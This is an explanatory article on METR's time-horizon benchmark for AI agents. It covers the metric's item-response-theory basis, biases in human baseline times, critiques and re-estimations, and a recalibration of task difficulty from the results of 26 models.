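# Keeping long-task benchmarks for AI agents calibrated as the agents improve

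## How task length measures AI agents, and the test theory behind it

A time horizon measures what an AI agent can do in units of human working time. An agent is an AI model plus the software that gives it tools and runs it through a task. An agent with a time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled human two hours. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published horizons for more than thirty models. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

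An ordinary benchmark is a list of problems, and the score is the share that a model solves. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher says that models usually start with scores near the bottom, and developers improve them until the scores reach the top and stop moving. To compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025, people had to compare different benchmarks and roughly judge how much harder the newer one was. METR wanted to plot models from the whole period on one scale. The resulting chart has reached readers well beyond the field, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it helped build support for slowing AI development.

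The rating holds only while three conditions are met. The task suite (the fixed set of tasks on which METR scores agents) needs enough hard tasks that the best agents still fail some. The human times have to be accurate. Success on a task also has to be the same evidence of general ability for every agent, rather than reflecting, say, practice on that very task. During 2025 and 2026, each of these conditions weakened in some cases. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Schools and examination boards have dealt with similar problems for decades, and their methods fit METR's data rather well because a time horizon is a kind of test score.

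### From timed tasks to a horizon

To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to make timed attempts at it, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in 20, 30 and 90 minutes, for example, the geometric mean is 38 minutes and the ordinary average is 47. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Where no usable timing existed, a researcher estimated the human time, which is one of several reasons to treat these times as approximate.

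METR runs each agent several times on each of the same tasks, because an agent that passes on one run may fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the newest results, gives six. In each run, the model issues commands, and the surrounding software executes them and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. A program then scores the answer. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark at a human level of performance, so that every run counts as a success or a failure.

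In the last step, METR plots an agent's success rate on each task against the time the task takes a human, with time on a logarithmic scale. Most agents succeed nearly 100% of the time on the short tasks and almost never on the long ones. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results, and the human time at which the curve crosses 50% is that agent's 50% time horizon. Raising the success threshold to 80% gives a shorter horizon from the same curve. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, so each task is weighted by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Without this weighting, a large family would dominate the fit.

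METR's suite has three parts. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) are single steps, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Most of the tasks are Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST), which vary widely in length. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial backtesting program thirtyfold with custom graphics-card code takes eight hours. RE-Bench consists of open-ended problems in machine learning research. In one, the agent has to restore as much performance as it can to a neural network whose embeddings, the numbers that represent words, have been scrambled.

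| Part | Tasks in TH1.0 (March 2025) | Tasks in TH1.1 (January 2026) | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | about 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours |
| Total | 170 | 228 | |

METR timed the parts differently. It wrote the SWAA tasks because it wanted a chart going back to 2019, and even the shortest HCAST tasks were too hard for GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. METR's own staff supplied the SWAA times, using a web tool accurate enough for tasks of a second or two. For RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to do as well as they could, and their average score became the pass mark. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced the larger suite, attributes the growth entirely to additional HCAST tasks. Another suite, TH2, followed in November 2026 with much longer tasks.

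### The formula, with GPT-5 as an example

Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds at a task, t the task's human time in minutes, and h the base-2 logarithm of the agent's 50% horizon. The curve is then

logit p = β (h − log₂ t)

where logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Even odds have a logit of zero, so the curve passes through 50% exactly where log₂ t equals h, that is, where the human time equals the horizon. Base 2 makes the unit on the time axis one doubling.

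The slope β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. With a large β an agent does nearly everything below its horizon and almost nothing above it. With a small β the decline is gradual: the agent fails some short tasks and manages some very long ones. For any success threshold q, the horizon follows from turning the formula round:

log₂ t = h − logit(q) / β

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on TH1.0. Success rates of 80% and 50% correspond to logits of ln 4, or about 1.386, and zero. The logit therefore falls by 1.386 as human time rises from 25 to 137 minutes, which is log₂(137/25), or about 2.45, doublings. Dividing 1.386 by 2.45 gives a slope β of about 0.565 per doubling.

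GPT-5's slope of 0.565 means that each doubling of human time multiplies its odds of success by e^(−0.565), or about 0.57. Its predicted success rate is 64% at 68 minutes, 50% at 137 minutes, 36% at 274 minutes and 24% at about nine hours. With the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would have been 52 minutes if the slope were 1 and 12 minutes if it were 0.4. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the curve with natural logarithms, which makes the same slope about 0.81.

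These numbers are imprecise. A thread by tdko on the discussion forum LessWrong gives 95% confidence intervals of 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. Combining the ends of those intervals would not give a valid range for β, because both horizons come from one curve and tend to move together. The figures also depend on the task suite. On TH1.1, METR re-estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists it at 3 hours 23 minutes. The model itself did not change, and most of the difference between 137 and 214 minutes comes from the change of tasks and chance variation between runs.

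### What a horizon of two hours means

METR (2026), in a January note on the metric's limitations, defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long tasks take a person, though it is commonly misread as how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon, since an agent could work for a whole day on a problem that a person solves in ten minutes.

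The tasks are meant to be serial, meaning that each is a single piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, as in debugging a system where every repair exposes another fault. This requirement prevents task length from being inflated by adding up separate problems. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

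The human in the definition is also skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the code may need far less time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a working day. METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks also leave out the meetings and unclear goals that such an employee deals with.

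The 50% success rate is an average over tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for many tasks near the horizon, something other than length largely determined whether GPT-5 succeeded.

### The trend of 2019 to 2025

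The trend in horizons attracted more attention than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues computed horizons for 12 frontier models (models among the most capable of their time). The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The logarithms of the horizons lay close to a straight line when plotted against release date, with a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled about as fast, every 204 days.

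The authors trusted the slope of this line more than any point on it. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every agent's horizon comes out too long, and the line moves up without tilting. This argument is good as long as errors in the tasks affect all agents alike. It is weaker if some tasks are unusually easy only for recent agents, or if the strongest agents no longer fail any tasks, because the error then grows with release date and changes the slope.

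The 2025 figures are out of date. The longest METR horizon that Epoch AI lists is 17 hours 25 minutes, and later estimates of the doubling time are under seven months.

### An item response model with human time as difficulty

METR's formula comes from item response theory (IRT), the statistics behind many large school and admissions tests. In IRT a question is an "item", and the probability of a correct answer depends on the ability of the person and the difficulty of the item. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960:

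logit p = θ − b

Here θ is the pupil's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the pupil has an even chance of answering correctly, and when ability is one unit greater, the chance is 73%. The statistician knows neither number beforehand and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a grid of right and wrong answers alone. An item counts as hard if even able pupils tend to miss it, and getting hard items right raises a pupil's estimated ability.

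If all agents have the same β, METR's formula becomes Rasch's equation, with θ = βh and b = β log₂ t. The agent's ability is then its log horizon and the task's difficulty is its log human time, both multiplied by β. Rasch's model estimates difficulty from the answers, whereas METR measures it by timing humans, before any agent has attempted the task. A four-minute task would therefore keep that rating even if every agent failed it.

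Kwa and colleagues chose this approach deliberately. In ordinary IRT, an agent's score can shift when other agents join the analysis, because their results change the estimated difficulties. A time horizon depends only on the agent's own runs. It is also expressed in minutes, whereas an IRT ability is an abstract number that still has to be interpreted. The approach gives up the part of IRT that helps in designing tests, such as the information function, which shows how much an item contributes to the precision of a score at a given level of ability.

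A smaller departure from Rasch's model is that METR's standard model gives each agent its own slope. The usual extension of Rasch's model, the two-parameter model, instead gives each item its own slope, because some questions separate weak from strong pupils more sharply than others. With a slope for each agent, two agents' curves can cross, so that one agent leads at 50% and the other at 80%, which cannot happen in Rasch's model. The evidence favours a single slope for all agents, as separate slopes seem to add more noise than information. METR left out one task family at a time, fitted several kinds of curve to the rest, and checked the predictions for the missing family. The single slope did best on both measures of error. In their own cross-validation on 228 tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat METR's standard version on all but one of 12 measures.

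Nguyen and Fithian point to the Lexile Framework, which many American schools use to match children with books, as a precedent for anchoring ability to an outside quantity. Its developers compute a text's difficulty from sentence length and word rarity, so nobody has to read it first, and use Rasch's model to place readers on the same scale. A reader's score marks the difficulty of text that he or she should understand at a rate of about 75%. METR uses tasks instead of texts, human time instead of sentence length and word frequency, and a threshold of 50%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, also an IRT model, leaves its scale unanchored. This allows it to pool many benchmarks, but a score of 150 means little to someone who has not seen the other scores.

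An outside quantity is useful only to the extent that it tracks difficulty. Short sentences of common words can still be hard to follow, and time has a comparable weakness. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, about as long as solving a simple differential equation takes people who know how, yet the equation is harder in some sense. Rein answered that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models could already solve Olympiad mathematics that few humans can, but they often failed at chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. He thought that length, as a rough stand-in for the number of actions a task needs, might come closer to measuring agency.

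That is a reason to care about long tasks, but only results can show whether human time predicts which tasks are hard for agents. In the 2025 data it predicted this fairly well, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. GPT-5's results suggest that the remaining variation is large enough to matter, because among tasks near its own horizon it consistently completed some and consistently failed others.

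### Terms from educational testing

*Item calibration* means trying out test questions to estimate, on a common scale, how difficult each one is and how sharply it separates weak test-takers from strong ones. For example, an examination board setting a mathematics paper for fourteen-year-olds might try new questions on a few thousand pupils before using them. Applying the same procedure to agents gives a task's *AI difficulty*, which is based on the agents' results rather than on how long the task takes humans.

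The board also sets a second paper in September for pupils who were ill in June. *Equating* puts scores from two versions of a test on one scale, so that a given score means the same on both. If the June paper was harder, 61 marks in June may be worth 66 in September. The board can work this out by including some of the same questions in both papers. TH1.0 and TH1.1 share many tasks, so they can be equated in the same way.

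*Linking* is a looser relation, between tests that measure different things. The board might predict physics marks from mathematics marks quite well for the average pupil, but it would not let anyone take one exam in place of the other.

A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when it is easier for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. For example, a probability problem about the rules of cricket may favour pupils who play cricket. The groups must be of equal ability because strong pupils should do better than weak ones on a good question. For agents, the groups might be models from two developers.

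Suppose a publisher prints the cricket problem in a revision guide, and the next year more pupils get it right, though they are no better at probability. This is *item drift*, a change in an item's difficulty over time that changes in general ability do not explain. A developer can cause it by training an agent on a task or a very similar one.

A test has a *ceiling effect* when strong candidates solve nearly everything, so their scores no longer distinguish them. University mathematicians who sat the school paper would all score 58, 59 or 60 out of 60, and the differences would reflect slips and the occasional faulty question. A logistic curve can hide the problem because it still yields a horizon for an agent that passes almost every task. That estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the hardest tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned beside its chart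 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

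## Human completion times as the measuring scale

An agent that solves a task is credited with the time a human takes to complete it, so any error in that time carries over into the agent's time horizon. In its January note on the metric's limitations, METR writes that it did only as much work as it needed for a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people are both so expensive.

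### How METR obtains the times

METR calls its timed attempts baselines and the people who make them baseliners. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin compiles details of the HCAST baselines from METR's papers. METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they made 563 attempts. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time. METR took times only from the successful attempts, and TH1.0 used 286 of them for its 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin suspects that easy tasks had more and hard ones fewer.

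When nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, METR relies on a researcher's estimate, sometimes made with an expert's help. Most of the longest tasks have only such an estimate. METR timed people on five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1, compared with six of 14 in TH1.0. The horizons of the strongest agents depend heavily on these long tasks.

In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR estimated the error in these times by taking tasks that several people had completed and comparing each person's time with the geometric mean. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length. If a task really takes two hours, about four out of five successful attempts should therefore take between 40 minutes and six hours. Averaging reduces the error, and on METR's figures the geometric mean of three attempts would be within a factor of about 1.8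 of the true length in 80% of cases.

Researchers' estimates are less accurate. METR compared estimates made before people were timed with the measured times, and 80% fell within a factor of four. That check covers only tasks that somebody finished. Estimates are often used for tasks that nobody finished, where the errors could well be larger. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of the contributor's own task, for which METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one.

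### Biases and their directions

Random errors in the human times partly cancel across a suite of 228 tasks, but errors in the same direction do not. If METR's human times are too short, its horizons are too short as well.

Counting only successful attempts makes the times too short. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR's method gives a geometric mean of about 2.4 hours. The third attempt is some evidence that the task can take more than eight hours, and even counting it as exactly eight raises the mean to 3.6 hours. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for partly observed durations, can use such incomplete attempts, and METR acknowledges that it would lengthen the measured times. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. If so, a full survival analysis would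 overcorrect, since it would treat a failure caused by a misread instruction as evidence of a long task.

Time limits also shorten the measured times, especially for tasks on which people vary widely. The HCAST contributor compares a task that takes people one to 10 hours with one that takes them one to 100, with all durations equally likely. Under an eight-hour limit, the geometric mean time of those who finish would be about four hours for either task. Without the limit, the means would be about 4.8 hours and 39 hours. Only 7% of people would finish the second task within the limit, so METR might well get no time for it. If one person did succeed, the task would enter the suite at a small fraction of its usual length.

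The baseliners' unfamiliarity with the code, by contrast, lengthens the horizons. In a small METR comparison on issues from its own software, the engineers who maintain it were five to 18 times faster than baseliners. This is not an error under METR's definition, which refers to a skilled newcomer, but it makes the horizons too long as a guide to an experienced employee's work.

METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are shorter than the average baseliner would have needed, while those for easy tasks are about right. The strongest agents' horizons would then be too short, and growth would look slower than it is. Public data do not show whether this happened.

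Even the choice of average matters. METR puts the effect of using ordinary averages instead of geometric means at about 25% longer times.

### Errors that leave the doubling time alone

A bias in the human times changes the doubling time only if it is proportionally different for short and long tasks. The table shows four invented agents released 14 months apart, with measured horizons that double every seven months. In the third column, every human time is twice as long as it should be. In the last column, the times for 15-minute tasks are right, but the overstatement grows by a factor of 1.41 with each fourfold increase in length, so a recorded 16 hours is really less than six.

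| Release | Measured horizon | Corrected, if all times are twice too long | Corrected, if the error grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Month 14 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Month 28 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Month 42 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 5 hours 39 minutes |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 9.3 months |

Halving every horizon subtracts the same amount from each logarithm, so the line moves down and keeps its slope. The growing error tilts it. In general, if the correct time is c·tᵏ when the recorded time is t, the corrected horizon satisfies

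log h(correct) = log c + k · log h(recorded)

The constant c does not affect growth, but the doubling time is divided by k. In the last column, k is 0.75, so the doubling time is 7 / 0.75, or about 9.3.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human times affects METR's results. METR's standard analysis treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead estimated the horizons and the doubling time with three sources of uncertainty included: failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the rough estimates for tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

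The horizons were less stable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. The increase is modest because METR's intervals already account for the uncertainty from sampling tasks, which often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. If the two sources of uncertainty are independent, a 14% widening means that human times contribute a little over half as much uncertainty as task sampling.

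Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Given METR's explanation for the failures, this is probably closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, which would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would arise if, for example, the baseliners as a group were slower than the engineers a reader has in mind. Collecting more attempts from the same baseliners would not reduce it.

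The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people got the harder tasks. Such a bias could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle the question.

METR argues that the trend is robust because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overstated by a factor of three relative to the shortest, with the error growing smoothly in between, the effect on the doubling time would be modest. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings and a factor of three is 1.6, so the true range would be 11.7 doublings. The true doubling time would then be about 14% longer than the measured one, which is a small correction for growth over many years.

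Over a shorter period the same error matters more. On TH1.1, horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, an increase of 6.5 doublings. If the times at the upper end were too long by a factor of three relative to those at the lower end, the true number of doublings would be 4.9, and the doubling time would be about a third longer than measured. In the January note, METR credits Tom Cunningham, one of its researchers, with a similar caution that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the measured acceleration of progress in 2025.

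### Random errors at the top of the suite

Even random errors in the recorded human times inflate the measured horizons of the strongest agents. The tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number whose times are too long, because overestimating a task's time moves it toward the top of the range. If a task that really takes four hours is recorded as taking 16, an agent that can do four-hour work solves it and gets credit for a 16-hour success. In the middle of the range, tasks with underestimated times partly offset this error, but at the top there are few longer tasks whose times could be underestimated.

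In the March note, METR estimated the size of this effect for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon of just under 12 hours was then the longest. Its simplest test lowered every task length above eight hours to exactly eight. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, and some horizons still exceeded eight hours. METR concluded that gross overestimates of a few long tasks were not responsible for the long horizons. However, the test would miss overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

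METR also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR could not remove the unknown errors in the task lengths, so it added more in several steps. At each step it refitted the horizon on 200 altered datasets, tracing how the horizon rose as the noise increased. It then extended this curve back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. With a single slope for all agents, the initial estimate was lower and fell by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes.

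The extrapolation is fragile. When METR added about as much noise as it believes the data already contain, the horizon stayed the same in some simulations and rose by 150% in others. Overall, METR thinks noise in human times may inflate the 50% horizons of frontier models, and that correcting for it would lower them by about 30%, though it cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The correction made no substantial difference for models before Opus 4.5.

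This correction and the one for failed human attempts have opposite signs and similar sizes, so they might roughly cancel for a model like Opus 4.6. They would not cancel for earlier models, because the noise hardly affects those models' horizons. A horizon adjusted with only one of the corrections should therefore not be treated as the true horizon.

### Witkin's case against the baseliners

Witkin argues that the human times are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. He first objects to the sample, a small group from one professional network, many of whom supplied times for several tasks. He argues that such a group cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans".

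Witkin also objects to how METR paid people. They received $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so working more slowly earned them more hourly pay. One bonus rewarded success, and another went to the fastest person on each task, equal to their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. If a task took four hours on average and paid $80 an hour, the speed bonus would be $320, while an extra hour of work would earn $80. Someone with no hope of being fastest would gain by working slowly, but a strong contender would risk losing the larger bonus. Witkin is right that hourly pay probably lengthened some completion times, but nobody has measured by how much.

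Witkin's most concrete evidence comes from METR's checks, in which staff watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. These findings and the speed of METR's maintainers persuaded him that the human times are inflated, possibly by a lot.

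Witkin argues that inflated times could change the chart's slope, because the inflation need not be uniform. This answers the common reply that inflated times only shift the whole chart. Expertise saves little time on very short tasks, but a specialist might do a "long" task in a fraction of the recorded time. With more specialists in the sample, recorded times would fall most on the long tasks, and the doubling time would lengthen, as in the last column of the table above.

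This is possible, but the recordings also contain evidence of an error in the other direction. If a person spends five minutes of a ten-minute task on instructions, the work itself takes only five minutes. Subtracting five minutes from both this task and an eight-hour task raises the ratio of their lengths from 48 to 95, almost one extra doubling. Measured growth across that range would then be too slow. Nobody has shown which of the two effects is larger.

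METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared, but its January note addresses several of the same points. METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. It considers its conventions reasonable judgment calls and thinks applying them consistently mattered most. To support the trend, it cites the wide range of task lengths and a sensitivity analysis in which independent errors in the human times barely changed the results.

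Witkin expected confidence intervals for the human times to be "enormous", and for a single task they are. This uncertainty affects horizons much less, because each horizon is estimated from many tasks. His objections are much stronger against taking a horizon literally, since an agent with a five-hour horizon may be matching work that an insider would finish in one hour or less.

### Inferring human times from agents' results

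Since timing people is slow and costly, researchers have looked for a way to do without it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate human times from the pattern of agents' successes and failures. They start with the two-parameter model, in which θ is an agent's ability, b a task's AI difficulty and a the task's slope:

logit p = a (θ − b)

The data come from METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (real software issues), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), Cybench (security puzzles), and GDPval (work from 44 occupations). Because some agents attempted tasks from more than one benchmark, the model can place all the tasks on one scale.

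That scale has no natural unit. To convert it to minutes, Liu and colleagues took METR's tasks, for which human times exist, and fitted a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line relating AI difficulty to log human time accounts for 81% of the variation in log human time. Each extra unit of AI difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. The line can then be used to predict the human time for any other task on the scale from its difficulty alone. The method gives horizons for the best agents of each period that double about every six months, which the authors regard as independent support for METR's trend.

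On its own, the theoretical argument for the straight line is circular. Liu and colleagues assume that capability grows exponentially, which makes θ rise steadily with time. They then take from METR that horizons also grow exponentially, and infer that θ, and therefore b, must be proportional to log human time. Their argument therefore cannot also show that horizons grow exponentially. The fit to METR's tasks gives the line some separate support, though Nguyen and Fithian, who allowed the line to bend, found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes.

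The conversion to minutes also depends entirely on METR's timings. If METR's times were all twice too long, BRIDGE's would be too. An error that grows with task length would also carry over to BRIDGE. If one unit of difficulty should correspond to 1.8 times as much human time instead of 2.26, the six-month doubling time would become 8.3 months, and METR's estimate would lengthen in the same proportion. The two methods would still agree, so comparing them cannot reveal such an error.

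The rise in ability depends less on METR's tasks. The dataset has no METR results for models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so the estimates of θ for later models come from the other benchmarks. Progress on those benchmarks did not slow, which is evidence of continued growth that doesn't rely on METR's tasks.

BRIDGE has also been tested twice against human times from outside METR. On Cybench, 92.3% of its predictions were between half and twice the time the first competitors took to solve the puzzle, and the predictions explained 45% of the variation. They were closer than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were consistently too high. The match in minutes is weak evidence that the absolute scale is right, because first-solve times measure the fastest competitors, while METR's times describe a typical skilled newcomer.

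On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions rose with the four rough time bands that human reviewers had assigned, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. In a comment at Transformer, which published his article, Witkin objects that annotators on other benchmarks often guess the task times, so agreement between benchmarks may reflect shared errors.

Calculating a time horizon from predicted human times instead of measured ones creates a deeper problem. A short task that agents fail for a reason unrelated to length, such as difficulty interpreting images, would be assigned a long human time because they fail it. Agents would then appear to struggle with long tasks by construction. METR's measured times avoid this because they don't depend on how agents perform.

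BRIDGE is also least useful where human times are scarcest. An item response model cannot reliably estimate the difficulty of a task that every agent fails, so Liu and colleagues excluded the Cybench puzzles that no model had solved. People still have to attempt the hardest tasks in a suite, and each attempt costs more for the much longer tasks in TH2.

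## A recalibration of 228 tasks from the agents' own results

Even an accurate human time can be a poor guide to how hard agents find a task. METR's formula equates difficulty with the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two should make a task harder by the same amount as going from eight hours to 16. METR's March note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty and lists a separate estimate of AI difficulty among the changes METR had not yet made. Nguyen and Fithian made that change in October 2026, using the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 to estimate how difficulty rises with human time.

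### A curve instead of a straight line

Their starting point is the version of METR's formula with a single slope for all agents. If θ is an agent's ability and β the common slope, then

logit p = θ − β log₂ t

and the 50% horizon is the human time at which log₂ t equals θ/β.

Nguyen and Fithian's first model changes one term:

logit p = θ − β f(log₂ t)

Here f converts human time into difficulty. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that never decreases. The steeper f is, the more a small increase in task length raises the difficulty for agents. Doubling f and halving β would give identical predictions, so a convention fixes the units of f. An agent's horizon is the human time at which f reaches θ/β.

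METR had already tried flexible curves in March, including a monotone spline, but it fitted a separate curve to each agent. None of them predicted unseen tasks as well as the straight line with a single slope. A curve fitted to one agent is based only on that agent's successes and failures, so many of its bends are probably noise. All 26 AIs share Nguyen and Fithian's curve, so a bend in it means that tasks of a certain length are unusually easy or hard for AIs in general.

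### A difficulty for every task

The first model still gives any two ten-minute tasks the same difficulty. The second is a full item response model, in which each task has a difficulty b of its own:

logit p = θ − β b

b = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The curve f now gives only the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. The family effect raises or lowers the difficulty of related tasks together. If agents are bad at crosswords, for example, all the crosswords are harder than their human times suggest. The family effect replaces METR's 1/√n weighting, a rule of thumb that reduces the influence of large families. The task effect covers whatever is peculiar to a single task. Nguyen and Fithian also let the typical size of both effects vary with task length, so human time can predict difficulty better at some lengths than at others.

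The procedure estimates each task's difficulty from a provisional curve and the agents' results, then refits the curve and the agents' abilities to those difficulties. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Each difficulty estimate is a compromise between the value predicted from the human time and the agents' actual results. A ten-minute task that nearly all 26 AIs fail ends up well above the curve, but one with only a few results stays closer to it.

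An agent that passes a task once will usually pass it again, so repeated runs shouldn't be treated as independent. The second model has a parameter for this correlation, which keeps agents with many runs per task from dominating the fit. If the correlation were 0.5, eight runs would carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Liu and colleagues, whose BRIDGE method also estimates difficulty from results, took a simpler approach and counted an agent as having solved a METR task if at least half its runs succeeded.

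The second model predicts success on a new task by averaging over the difficulties that tasks of that length can have. If half of all one-hour tasks are two logits harder than average and half are two logits easier, an agent whose ability is one logit above the average difficulty succeeds on 27% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones, or 61% overall. It would succeed on 73% if all the tasks were of average difficulty. For an agent whose ability equals the average difficulty, the rates are 12% and 88%, and the mean is still 50%. So, for a given curve and given abilities, the spread in difficulty shortens the 80% horizon but does not change the 50% horizon.

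A difficulty estimated this way depends on more than how demanding the work is. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which fits a simple item response model to agents' results, warns that such estimates can also reflect whether a task is feasible, how strictly it is scored and how familiar it is to the agents, as well as noise. A ten-minute task would look very hard if its scoring program rejected correct answers over a formatting detail.

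### How the models did on unseen tasks

A curve that can bend will always fit its own data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups of about 16, fitted each model on four groups, predicted the results for the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. Splitting by family matters because a model fitted to three crosswords has an unfair advantage in predicting the results for a fourth.

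They graded the predictions with four scores:

- The log score penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a model predicts a 90% chance of success, the penalty is 0.11 when the agent succeeds and 2.30 when it fails, so confident mistakes are expensive.
- The Brier score is the squared gap between prediction and outcome. The same two penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, so no single mistake can cost more than one point.
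- The other two test the horizons directly, one at 50% and one at 80%. At 80%, every failure on a task shorter than the horizon costs 0.8 points and every success on a longer one costs 0.2. These costs balance where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, so a horizon in the wrong place raises the total. At 50%, both kinds of error cost half a point.

The horizon scores are noisy at any single threshold, so Nguyen and Fithian averaged them over nearby thresholds, for example from 45% to 55%. They calculated each of the four scores with three weightings, for a total of 12 measures: every task counting equally, every family counting equally, and METR's compromise between the two. All of the scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters cannot expect to score better by stating a probability they don't believe.

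Both of their models do better than the straight line on all 12 measures, but the measures share the same runs and overlap heavily, so this is much weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. Much of the improvement comes from six AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these six, the new 50% horizon lies outside METR's 95% confidence interval. For most individual AIs, the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the new models predict better, so the case for the new models rests on the pooled results. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and both new models give almost the same curve.

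The recalibration therefore mostly changes the estimated horizons of older models. It gives little reason to doubt those of recent frontier models, where the main worries are the shortage of hard tasks and the unreliable human completion times for the longest ones.

### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

The improvement comes from the shape of f. AI difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rises almost in a straight line. A typical 30-minute task in METR's suite is therefore only a little harder for agents than a typical three-minute task, but a typical five-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one, even though human time increases tenfold in both cases. So an agent needs to improve much less to extend its horizon from three to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours.

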